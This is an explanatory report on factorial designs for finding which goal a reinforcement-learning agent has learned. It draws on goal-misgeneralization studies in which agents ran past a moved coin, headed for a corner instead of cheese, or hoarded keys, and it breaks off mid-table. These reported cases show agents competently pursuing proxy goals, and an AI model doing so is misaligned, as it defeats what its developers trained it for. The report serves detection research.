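# Factorial designs for testing what reinforcement-learning agents pursue

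## Why training leaves an agent's goal ambiguous, and what crossing features adds

A factorial experiment varies several conditions and tests them in combination. Researchers at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England ran such experiments in the nineteenth century, and the statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1926 that they were more efficient than studying one condition at a time. The method is useful in reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act from a numerical reward. If the object that brings the reward has the same colour, shape and place in every training episode, the reward doesn't determine which of these properties the trained agent will pursue when they no longer occur together. In a factorial test, an experimenter presents the properties in different combinations and infers from the agent's behaviour which ones it responds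 to.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as what happens when an agent still acts capably in new conditions but earns little reward, because it appears to optimize some other reward. In the paper's best-known case, an agent trained on a platform game with the coin always at the right-hand end mostly ran past the coin after the researchers moved it.

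An agent with this failure still acts competently, unlike one whose skills have broken down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still crossed the obstacles easily but followed that partner despite repeated penalties, which is a failure of goal. The distinction also matters for remedies. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings may become less clumsy if the model improves, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward it plans for is biased, a better model also makes it better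 at pursuing the wrong outcome.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. It compares the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of reward-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of "devices", fixed policies that optimize nothing. In a small gridworld, a path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for the path of a policy that had only memorized its route and got stuck. The definition also requires low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that it never formally specifies how low. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting.

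This report uses "pursues" in the sense of Shah and colleagues, who call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. Their definition does not require the agent to represent the goal internally or desire it. An agent therefore pursues red objects if it goes to them, and leaves others alone, across scenes in which everything else changes, whether or not any part of its network represents redness.

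During training, several goals are often consistent with the same behaviour. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every training condition. They prove that in such an environment, a training method that can output any agent fully capable under the training conditions can output one that optimizes the wrong objective elsewhere, provided the two objectives diverge enough there. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods favour some goals over others. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, poses the problem of calculating that likelihood for a very simple case, in which a coin on a line is always at the right end during training, so "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit the data perfectly. For linear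 policies, the input encoding determines which goal is learned, but for networks of finite width, even width two, the probability of learning "move right" is unknown. Theory can't yet determine what a given agent has learned, so the agent has to be tested.

An ambiguous goal can do harm even when the training data partly resolves the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a gridworld where shields protect it from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of each one. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. The training data contained very little information that separates the goal of collecting apples from the goal of gathering shields. Features that always, or nearly always, vary together during training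 are *confounded in training*.

### One red star at the right-hand wall

The agent in the running example and all its numbers are made up. It trains in a room with one red star, always at the right-hand wall, and earns a reward for reaching the star. A *feature* (statisticians say factor) is a property of the test scene that the experimenter varies, and a *level* is one value of a feature.

| Feature | + (as in training) | − (changed) |
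|---|---|---|
| A, colour | red | blue |
| B, shape | star | disc |
| C, position | right-hand wall | left-hand wall |
| D, count | one | three |

A *cell* is one combination of levels. The experimenter tests each cell over many episodes. Count stays at + for now, so every test scene has a single object. A cell's name gives the signs for colour, shape and position, in that order, so −++ is a blue star at the right-hand wall. The response is the *approach rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the object before the time limit.

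With position also held at +, crossing colour and shape gives four cells. The next table gives approach rates in per cent for four possible agents. Each agent reaches the object in 90% of episodes when its goal leads there, and reaches it by accident in 10% when it does not.

| What the agent pursues | Red star | Blue star | Red disc | Blue disc | Colour effect | Shape effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
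| Red objects | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Red stars only | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Anything red or star-shaped | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| The right-hand wall | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns come from subtraction. For the agent that pursues only red stars, changing a star from blue to red raises the approach rate from 10 to 90, an effect of 80 points. The textbook *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* writes this as ME(A|B+), the effect of A (colour) at the + level of B (shape). Changing a disc from blue to red has no effect, so ME(A|B−) is 0. The *main effect* of colour is the mean response at its + level minus the mean at its − level, averaged over the other features, which is (80 + 0)/2 = 40 here. The *interaction* of colour and shape is half the difference between colour's effect at the + level of shape and its effect at the − level,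 which is (80 − 0)/2 = 40. For the agent that pursues red objects of any shape, colour's effect is 80 for both stars and discs, so the interaction is zero.

### The training scenes as an experimental design

All four agents have the same rate in the first column, and that is the only column that training covers. The arithmetic behind this is worth writing out, because it also shows what extra training scenes would have to look like. The eight cells of colour, shape and position give eight approach rates, and those break down exactly into an average m and seven effects:

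rate = m + ½(A·a + B·b + C·c + AB·ab + AC·ac + BC·bc + ABC·abc)

Capital letters stand for effects, and a, b and c are each +1 or −1, depending on that feature's level. The three-way interaction, ABC, is half the difference between the AB interaction at the + level of position and that at the − level.

In the all-plus cell every sign is +1, so the training success rate equals the average, m, plus half the sum of all seven effects. A 90% success rate fixes this total but not the eight unknown values that make it up. To estimate the effect of colour, an experimenter needs at least one scene at the − level of colour, and training includes none. In experimental design terms, colour is *aliased* with the average, because the two have the same pattern of signs in the tested cells and no analysis can separate them. Training for another million episodes in the same cell would only give a more precise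 estimate of the same total.

Now add a distractor, an object that brings no reward and that differs from the goal in colour, shape and position: a blue disc at the left-hand wall. Training now covers two cells, +++ and −−−. (The two objects share a scene, so the response becomes the share of episodes in which the agent goes to each; the signs stay as they were.) Subtracting one rate from the other gives

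rate(+++) − rate(−−−) = A + B + C + ABC

and averaging them gives m + ½(AB + AC + BC). The agent has learned to tell the star from the distractor, and the large difference proves it. But colour, shape and position share that one contrast, together with the three-way interaction. An effect of 80 for colour alone would produce it, and so would 80 for shape alone or 80 for position alone. The two-way interactions have disappeared into the average. Every scene still has one red star, so count has not varied at all and remains aliased with the average too.

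In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in procedurally generated mazes to reach an object of one fixed colour and shape, in some runs with a distractor. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They note that the training objective does not constrain behaviour towards new pairs. Even so, for agents trained without a distractor, a single score per object, fitted to part of an agent's choices, predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out. In agents trained on a single goal, shape tended to influence these choices more than colour. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of image-processing network they used. They tested only one architecture and one training algorithm, with a single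 random seed per agent, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The result still shows that an agent can come out of ambiguous training with a definite preference that the reward did nothing to select.

### Why changing one feature at a time falls short

One test is to change a single feature of the trained scene. Suppose we paint the star blue and the approach rate falls from 90 to 10. In the table above, this happens both to the agent that pursues red objects and to the agent that pursues only red stars. The drop shows that colour matters when the object is a star, but not whether it matters when the object is a disc.

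Adding a separate scene that changes only the shape distinguishes those two agents, but not the other two in the table. The agent that pursues anything red or star-shaped still reaches the blue star, because it is a star, and the red disc, because it is red. An experimenter who made only single changes would see 90% throughout for both this agent and the one that heads for the right-hand wall, and might conclude that neither feature matters, which is true only of the second. Distinguishing them requires the blue disc, which changes both features at once.

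The same gap remains when a single change lowers the rate only partway. Suppose each single change lowers it from 90% to 50%. If losing each feature lowers the rate by 40 points independently of the other, the rate for the blue disc will be 10% and the interaction will be 0. If the agent pursues only red stars but bumps into any other object half the time because the room is small, the rate for the blue disc will be 50% and the interaction will be 20 points. Telling these cases apart requires testing the blue disc, which changing one feature at a time never does.

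This also happens outside constructed examples. The statistician George Box described how engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested a change in heat treatment and a change in the curvature of the outer ring. The baseline bearing life was 18 on a relative scale. The new heat treatment alone raised it to 21, the new curvature alone raised it to 23, and both together raised it to 106.

Crossing also makes better use of the same number of episodes. With 800 episodes and three features, changing one feature at a time gives four cells of 200. The estimate of colour's effect then compares 200 episodes with 200 others, all with a star at the right-hand wall. Crossing the features gives eight cells of 100. The estimate of colour's main effect then compares 400 episodes with 400 others, and the same 800 episodes can be used to estimate the main effects of shape and position.

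### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even a complete set of crossed scenes cannot establish an agent's goal from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, as the output of a planner applied to a reward function. They prove that some planner connects any policy to any reward function, because a planner can return the same policy regardless of the reward. In a less contrived example, an agent that greedily maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that greedily minimizes its negative. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because degenerate pairs of this sort are among the simplest that fit.

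Levine states the same limit in terms of belief, noting that one pattern of behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. In the running example, approach rates of 90, 10, 10 and 10 fit an agent that pursues only red stars. They fit equally well an agent that pursues every star but whose network fails to distinguish blue objects from the background. This agent passes the blue star because its model of the room doesn't include it.

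Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish the problem of unknown competence from a milder one, in which two rewards call for the same behaviour in the scenes observed so far but different behaviour in others. Observing more scenes can resolve the milder ambiguity, and crossing features provides those scenes. But if an agent may be unable to see blue, testing more combinations of colour, shape and position won't by itself show whether it would pursue blue stars if it could see them. The experimenter has to assume something about the agent's competence or check it separately. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it needs little further training to do it well, which suggests one kind of check. If a few more episodes with a reward for blue stars are enough to make the agent reach them, blindness to blue becomes a less likely explanation, though the extra training might itself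 have taught the network to see the colour.

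## The two-object conflict test and what it cannot show

The most common way to find out which feature an agent has learned to pursue is a *conflict test*. The experimenter puts two objects in one scene, each of which shares a different feature with the training goal, and records which one the agent goes to. For the agent trained on a red star, the objects could be a red disc, which has the same colour, and a blue star, which has the same shape.

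### Four early experiments

This line of research began with four experiments by Langosco and colleagues, which they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The agents were networks that learned simple video games from screen pixels, with new levels generated by a program.

One game was CoinRun, the platform game in which the agent ran past the coin after the researchers moved it to a random place. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes hit it by chance, so the researchers worked out how often the agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the coin and finished the level somewhat less often than this baseline implies, which suggests that it was still slightly drawn to the coin. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

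In a maze game, the goal was cheese that always lay in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In another maze experiment, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so its position could not identify it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the agent had to pass through the line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that retraining with a different random seed can change such a preference.

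The remaining game had keys and chests. Opening a chest brought a reward and used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good way to earn reward. In test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of the keys.

| Experiment | Confounded in training | Tested | Left out |
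|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin, end of level | coin elsewhere against an end without a coin | a coin at the end against a coin elsewhere |
| Cheese | cheese, upper right corner | cheese elsewhere against an empty corner | cheese in the corner against cheese elsewhere |
| Line and gem | yellow, line | yellow gem against red line | yellow line against either; red gem; gem or red line alone |
| Keys and chests | collecting keys, earning reward | many keys with few chests | many of both; few of both |

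The keys and chests experiment has a similar limitation, though it isn't strictly a choice between two objects. Keys became plentiful and chests became scarce at the same time, so the result does not show which change made the agent's key-gathering conspicuous.

Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that capable agents can pursue the wrong goal, and one conflicting scene is enough to show that. They acknowledge that other objectives could explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for instance, might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. To test this, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time passed through and kept moving right.

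They came closest to crossing features when they examined the agent's critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. They compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This comparison fully crosses coin and position, because it includes images with and without the coin both at the end of the level and elsewhere. However, it cannot replace a crossed test of behaviour, because the critic and the policy had learned different things. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy moved the agent straight past that point.

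### Why the interaction cancels

Some algebra shows what a choice between two objects can measure. Suppose that each object has a value for the agent, in the thin sense that the agent tends to go to whichever object has the higher value. Let x₁ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let x₂ be +1 for a star and −1 for a disc. Any pattern of values over the four objects can then be written as

value = c + a·x₁ + b·x₂ + g·x₁x₂

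Here a, b and g are weights, whereas a and b in the earlier formula for the approach rate were signs. The main effects of colour and shape on value are 2a and 2b, and their interaction is 2g. The constant c is the average value of the four objects. The conflict test compares these two:

red disc: c + a − b − g

blue star: c − a + b − g

The difference between the two values is 2a − 2b. Each object has exactly one of the two trained features, so x₁x₂ is −1 for both, and g changes both values by the same amount and cancels, as does c. The contrast for colour is the contrast for shape with its sign reversed, so the two effects are aliased, and the interaction is aliased with the average.

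The next table applies this to the four agents introduced earlier. An object has a value of 1 if it satisfies the agent's goal and 0 otherwise. Both objects are the same distance from the agent, and both are away from the right-hand wall.

| What the agent pursues | Red star | Red disc | Blue star | Blue disc | a | b | g | Red disc minus blue star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
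| Red stars only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |
| Anything red or star-shaped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| The right-hand wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four agents have no preference between the red disc and the blue star. One has a *conjunctive goal*, which requires two or more features to be present together, and pursues neither object. Another pursues both equally, and the third is heading for the wall. If an experimenter counts only the episodes in which the agent reaches one of the objects, all three produce an even split.

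A clear preference rules out an exact tie between a and b, but agents with different goals can show the same preference. Suppose a red star is worth 10 to an agent, a red disc 1 and any blue object 0. The red disc is worth 1 more than the blue star, just as it is for an agent that pursues all red objects, yet the first agent's goal is mostly conjunctive. Its weights are a = 2.75, b = 2.25 and g = 2.25, and the test shows only that a is larger than b by 0.5.

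A preference also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the object it chooses. Suppose an agent heads for the right-hand wall and steers around anything blue. It might bump into the red disc in 10% of episodes and the blue star in 1%. Among the episodes in which it reaches either one, it "chooses" red 91% of the time. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent usually did go to the yellow gem, so accidental contact is a poor explanation of their 89% figure. But their result shows only which of the two features mattered more to the agent. The line shape might still have mattered a great deal, and the agent might have strongly preferred a yellow line to a yellow gem.

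### The cells that complete the test

To estimate all three weights, the experimenter must add both the red star, which has both features, and the object with neither feature. If only the red star is added, the experimenter can compare it with the red disc and with the blue star. The differences in value are 2b + 2g and 2a + 2g, respectively. Subtracting the first from the second gives 2a − 2b, which the conflict test already measured, so the three comparisons provide only two independent measurements for three unknown weights.

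| Comparison | Difference in value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Red disc against blue star | 2a − 2b | colour's effect minus shape's effect |
| Red star against blue star | 2a + 2g | effect of colour on stars |
| Red disc against blue disc | 2a − 2g | effect of colour on discs |
| Red star against red disc | 2b + 2g | effect of shape on red objects |
| Blue star against blue disc | 2b − 2g | effect of shape on blue objects |
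| Red star against blue disc | 2a + 2b | colour's effect plus shape's effect |

The effect of colour on stars minus its effect on discs is 4g. For the agent that pursues only red stars, those effects are 1 and 0, so g is ¼, as in the earlier table. Three well-chosen comparisons can determine all three weights, and the other three can serve as a check. If no single set of weights fits all six results, the agent's response to an object depends on what else is in the scene, and the formula is wrong for that agent.

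Even all six comparisons leave c unknown. Adding 10 to the value of every object changes none of the differences, so pairs alone can't distinguish an agent that wants red objects from one that dislikes them less than blue ones. Distinguishing them requires scenes with one object, which the agent can approach or leave alone. The experimenter can compare the approach rate with the rate at which the agent would touch an invisible object in the same place, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

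Presenting each of the four objects alone can determine all of c, a, b and g. It also keeps the number of objects at one, as in training. A conflict test always shows two objects, so it changes the number as well as the colour and shape, and an agent may respond to the change in number.

Testing objects one at a time can hide which one the agent prefers, though. An agent with nothing better to do may reach every object it finds even slightly attractive in 90% of episodes, and its first and second choices will then have the same approach rate. The conflict test can still rank those objects because the agent has to choose between them, so it is worth keeping in addition to the single-object cells.

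### The same dispute over image classifiers

The same problem arises in image recognition, because an object's shape and surface texture normally go together in photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which of the two convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, use to recognize objects. They used software to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, each showing one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks 17.2% to 42.9%.

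Geirhos and colleagues first presented the cues separately. The networks recognized nearly all the ordinary photographs and pure textures, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings. This could mean that the networks make little use of shape, or that they do poorly on images so unlike their training photographs. Because of the second possibility, the researchers turned to conflict images, which look more natural. An experimenter who tests an agent with one feature removed faces the same difficulty, since the agent may fail to approach an object because the scene is unfamiliar.

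The criticism of 2025 and 2026 is mostly about what the resulting score measures. The score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape and texture answers together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network which identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. They also tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With answers limited to the small set of labels the score uses, these networks identified the shape in 20% of cue-conflict images on average and the texture in 30%, so the score left out about half of their answers. When the networks could answer from their full list of labels, the figures fell to 4% and 21%.

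Such a ratio can also rise while the network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several networks from 32 bits to 2, the cue-conflict score showed a growing preference for shape, but the networks' sensitivity to both cues fell on separate sets of shape images and texture images. They measured sensitivity by the reciprocal of the correct label's rank among all the labels, so second place counts as ½ and hundredth place as 1/100. This measure gives the absolute level of sensitivity, which the ratio does not. But their shape images and texture images come from different classes of object, so the method measures each cue alone and has no cell in which the same two cues occur together.

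Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, also object that the usual cue-conflict score rises when a network gets worse at texture. Their alternative uses pairs of images, such as a wolf and an elephant, made of the same 16 square patches in different arrangements. A network gets credit only if it recognizes both images, and since the patches are identical, it has to use their arrangement. Across 86 models, this measure correlated at 0.64 with the cue-conflict score. Training on images with scrambled textures raised the cue-conflict score considerably but had little or no effect on the new measure. So a network's relative preference for shape over texture can change a lot while its ability to use overall shape hardly changes.

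In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) distinguish a network's preference when cues disagree from its reliance on each cue in ordinary images. They measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much of its original accuracy the network kept. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape.

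Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to zero when only colour remained. Together with the original images and the single suppressions, these tests cover seven of the eight combinations of shape, texture and colour. They used the double suppressions to confirm the trends from the single ones, but such data could also show whether one cue matters more when another is missing.

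In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenge the conclusion about shape. They accept the distinction between preference and reliance but object that shuffling and smoothing may do different amounts of damage. If shuffling destroys more of the information that identifies the object, it will lower accuracy more, even in a network that relies on both cues equally. They therefore used a fixed set of image measurements to estimate how much harder each alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which suppresses shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy to blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture after all.

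In this reply, Jiang and colleagues make a good case for matching the strength of the two changes, but they don't settle the question about the networks. Besides matching the damage, they replaced shuffling with warping, so the reversal may be partly due to the new method. Their blur, meant to remove texture, also reduced two measures of shape to 79% and 57% of their original values at a representative setting. They limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and images they tested.

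The same objection applies to conflict tests on agents. If changing red to blue alters far more of what the agent sees than changing star to disc, a "preference for colour" may partly reflect the larger size of the colour change. Adding the missing cells does not remove this problem, because it comes from the colours and shapes chosen as levels.

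## Choosing the features, their levels and the measure

Before running a factorial test, the experimenter has to decide what to vary, by how much, and what to record. Each decision limits the next, so it helps to take them in this order:

1. List the features that could have earned the reward in training.
2. Measure how strongly they were confounded.
3. Choose the levels of each feature.
4. Remove cells that are impossible or that the agent cannot see.
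5. Fix the measure before running any test episode.

### Features that could have earned the reward

A feature belongs on the list if an agent that pursued it alone would have earned all, or nearly all, of the training reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version of this criterion for two goals, the true one and a "proxy" that the agent might learn instead. A training maze fails to separate them if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. If cheese lies in the top left corner, for example, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Policies that are optimal for the true goal need not be optimal for the proxy, because the criterion concerns only whether pursuing the proxy would ever have lost the agent any reward.

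For the agent trained on one red star at the right-hand wall, colour, shape, size, brightness, position and count all meet the criterion. So does the route to the star, if the agent always starts in the same place. Some strategies need no object. Agents in Langosco and colleagues' maze game often could not see the goal, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest they may have learned a rule such as following the left-hand wall. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's own mazes, some agents reached one of two invisible objects in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.

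A feature left off the list stays at its training value in every cell. Suppose the agent pursues anything bright and all the test objects are bright. It will reach every object, and the experimenter will correctly conclude that colour, shape and position don't matter, without learning what does. No list is complete, though, and each two-level feature doubles the number of cells. Features that would make the test too large can vary at random from episode to episode, so that they aren't correlated with any feature under test.

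### How strongly the features varied together

The next step is to count how often one feature in each pair appeared without the other during training. Suppose the red star was at the right-hand wall in 9,900 of 10,000 training episodes and at the left-hand wall in the other 100. Colour and shape each appeared without the usual position in 1% of episodes, but never without each other. An agent that always headed for the right-hand wall would have lost at most 1% of the reward, and an agent that pursued red objects of any shape would have lost nothing.

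Is 1% enough to rule out the wall? Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it may not be. Put every return (the total reward from a maze, with later rewards counting for less) on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy earns the full return wherever the two goals agree and loses at most 1 in each maze that separates them. Its average loss is therefore no greater than the share of separating mazes. If training stops at any policy within 1% of the best possible return, and 1% of mazes separate the goals, then it can stop at this one. The proof shows only that this can happen, so they also ran experiments in three gridworlds, where a simulated mouse moves through a 13×13 maze:

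- In the first, the reward is for reaching cheese, and the proxy is the top left corner. The cheese lies in the corner in ordinary mazes and anywhere in separating ones.
- In the second, the reward is again for cheese, and the proxy is a dish. The two share a square in ordinary mazes and usually lie apart in separating ones.
- In the third, the reward is for opening chests, each of which uses up a key, and the proxy also values collecting keys. Ordinary mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests.

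The researchers varied the share of separating mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also trained agents on no separating mazes and on only separating mazes. They tested the agents on separating mazes. They compared a standard method, which draws mazes from a fixed mixture, with two methods that favour mazes where the agent has high *regret*, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible. Regret is hard to measure in practice, so they tried both an estimate, based on the best return seen so far in that maze, and the exact value, computed by solving the maze.

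| Training method | How it picks mazes | Result on separating mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | at random from the fixed mixture | pursued the proxy until separating mazes made up about 10% of training (corner, keys) or 1% (dish) |
| Prioritized level replay | replays stored mazes with high regret | pursued the cheese at 1% in the corner gridworld; with estimated regret, the least robust of the regret methods overall |
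| ACCEL | also adds edited copies of stored mazes | with exact regret, robust in all three gridworlds down to 0.001%; with estimated regret, worse than domain randomization on keys |

Evidently, no single percentage is safe. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, but the corner gridworld needed about 10% with the same kind of training. Longer training can lower the threshold a little. In the dish gridworld with 0.1% separating mazes, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1,500 million steps were not enough. A feature that varied separately from the others in a few per cent of training episodes should therefore still go into the test.

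The experimenter should also count the episodes the agent trained on, not the scenes its generator produced, because two agents with the same generator can have had very different training. The regret methods, for example, usually replayed separating mazes much more often than the generator produced them, and this is how they corrected the goal.

The dish gridworld also shows that the share of separating episodes is only part of the explanation. How prominently a feature appears in the input can matter as much as how often it predicts the reward. The agent's input is a stack of grids, or channels, each marking where one kind of object is. The researchers gave the cheese one channel and the dish six, to encourage the agent to learn the proxy. With only one dish channel, all the methods were somewhat robust even with few separating mazes. The extra channels made domain randomization much more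 likely to produce an agent that went for the dish.

### Colour as several features

Langosco and colleagues' agent, trained on a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and ran more than 10 million test episodes to find out what caused this choice. They used 5×5 mazes without dead ends, so that one object could never block the only way to the other, and redrew the objects in pure colours. In most conditions they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

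The agent receives the image as three grids of numbers, the red, green and blue channels. Yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. On a black background, the agent can find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and it gets the same reward in each case.

In the first tests, which used textured backgrounds, the result depended on which colour replaced yellow. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. When it was blue, some agents no longer navigated well. An experimenter who tried only the red line would have reported a general preference for colour, while one who tried only the green line would have reported that the preference depends on the seed.

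Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference between red and green partly to the background textures, whose brightness is uneven across the three colour channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

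This let the researchers test their explanation. On a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel, but a yellow gem is visible. An agent that relies on the green channel should therefore prefer a green line to a red line, and a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the first preference explained 56% of the variance in the second (R² = 0.56). The apparent choice between colour and shape was largely a choice between channels, and the random seed determined which channel an agent used.

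The explanation is incomplete, however. The relationship was weaker than the researchers expected, and one agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so the line shape seems to have mattered to it too. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which appears in only one channel against a black background, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why. The two objects are equally bright in the red channel, so an agent could distinguish them only by shape or by the green in the yellow line.

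A small sample can also miss rare exceptions, and one agent's results may not hold for others trained the same way. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, which appears in all three color channels, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well.

The running example has the same problem with colour. Changing the star from red to blue turns one channel off and another on:

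| Colour of the star | Red channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red (as in training) | on | off |
| Magenta | on | on |
| Black | off | off |
| Blue | off | on |

An agent that pursues anything bright in the red channel will approach a red star and ignore a blue one. An agent that approaches any star except those bright in the blue channel will do the same. Changing the star from red to blue changes both channels at once, so their effects are aliased. Only the first agent will approach a magenta star, and only the second will approach a black one, so either star can distinguish the two agents. An experimenter who suspects that the channels matter can replace the single feature "colour" with two features, "red channel" and "blue channel", each with two levels.

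Colour channels are only a first guess at how a network divides up colour, since its first layer can combine them. An easier precaution is to use two or three changed colours instead of one. If the approach rate falls by the same amount for blue, green and magenta, the choice of level probably isn't responsible for the drop. If it falls for blue and green but not for magenta, "red" doesn't correctly describe what the agent responds to.

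### Position

"At the right-hand wall" can mean a place in the image, a place beside a wall, or a place to the right of where the agent starts. If the agent starts in the middle of the room, moving the star to the left-hand wall changes its place in the image and its direction from the agent but leaves it beside a wall. An agent that searches along the walls may reach the star as often as before, so position will appear not to matter.

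The experimenter can use other scenes to distinguish these meanings. Placing the star in the middle of the floor tests whether a nearby wall matters. Drawing the whole room further to the left shifts the star's position in the image without changing its relation to the walls or the agent. If the agent starts at the right-hand wall, above the star, moving right no longer leads to the star, although the star is in its usual place. The experimenter can treat each meaning as a separate feature, or choose the one that best fits the training task and hold the others constant.

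Two positions may also be too few. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different square each time. Agents trained on more separating mazes, or with a more advanced method, generally did well with the cheese in more of these squares. Some agents still had "blind spots", cheese positions where they did badly despite doing well elsewhere. Each map of these results comes from a single agent, the first of eight seeds, so the location of a blind spot may be due to chance in that training run. But an experimenter who chose a blind spot as the changed position would greatly overestimate the effect of position.

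Moving an object can also make it harder to reach. When the cheese was in the corner, walls cut it off from the mouse in about 18% of the randomly generated mazes, compared with about 7% when it could be anywhere. Each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so a corner square's two neighbours are both walls in about 6% of mazes, while an interior square's four neighbours are all walls in only about 0.4%. Even a perfectly capable cheese-seeker would therefore show a position effect of about 11 percentage points. Experimenters can avoid this by checking that every test object is reachable and matching the distance from the agent's starting point across positions.

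### Count

Changing the number of objects from one to three changes what the approach rate measures. With three stars in the room, the experimenter must choose whether to count episodes in which the agent reaches at least one star, all three, or a particular one. Suppose an agent with no interest in stars wanders into any given star in 10% of episodes, independently of the others. It will reach at least one of three stars in 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of episodes. If the experimenter counts those episodes, adding two stars will appear to raise the approach rate by 17 percentage points.

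Two levels are rarely enough to find out what an agent has learned about number. Suppose an experimenter places a group of stars in an alcove and records how often the agent enters.

| What the agent pursues | One star | Two stars | Three stars |
|---|---|---|---|
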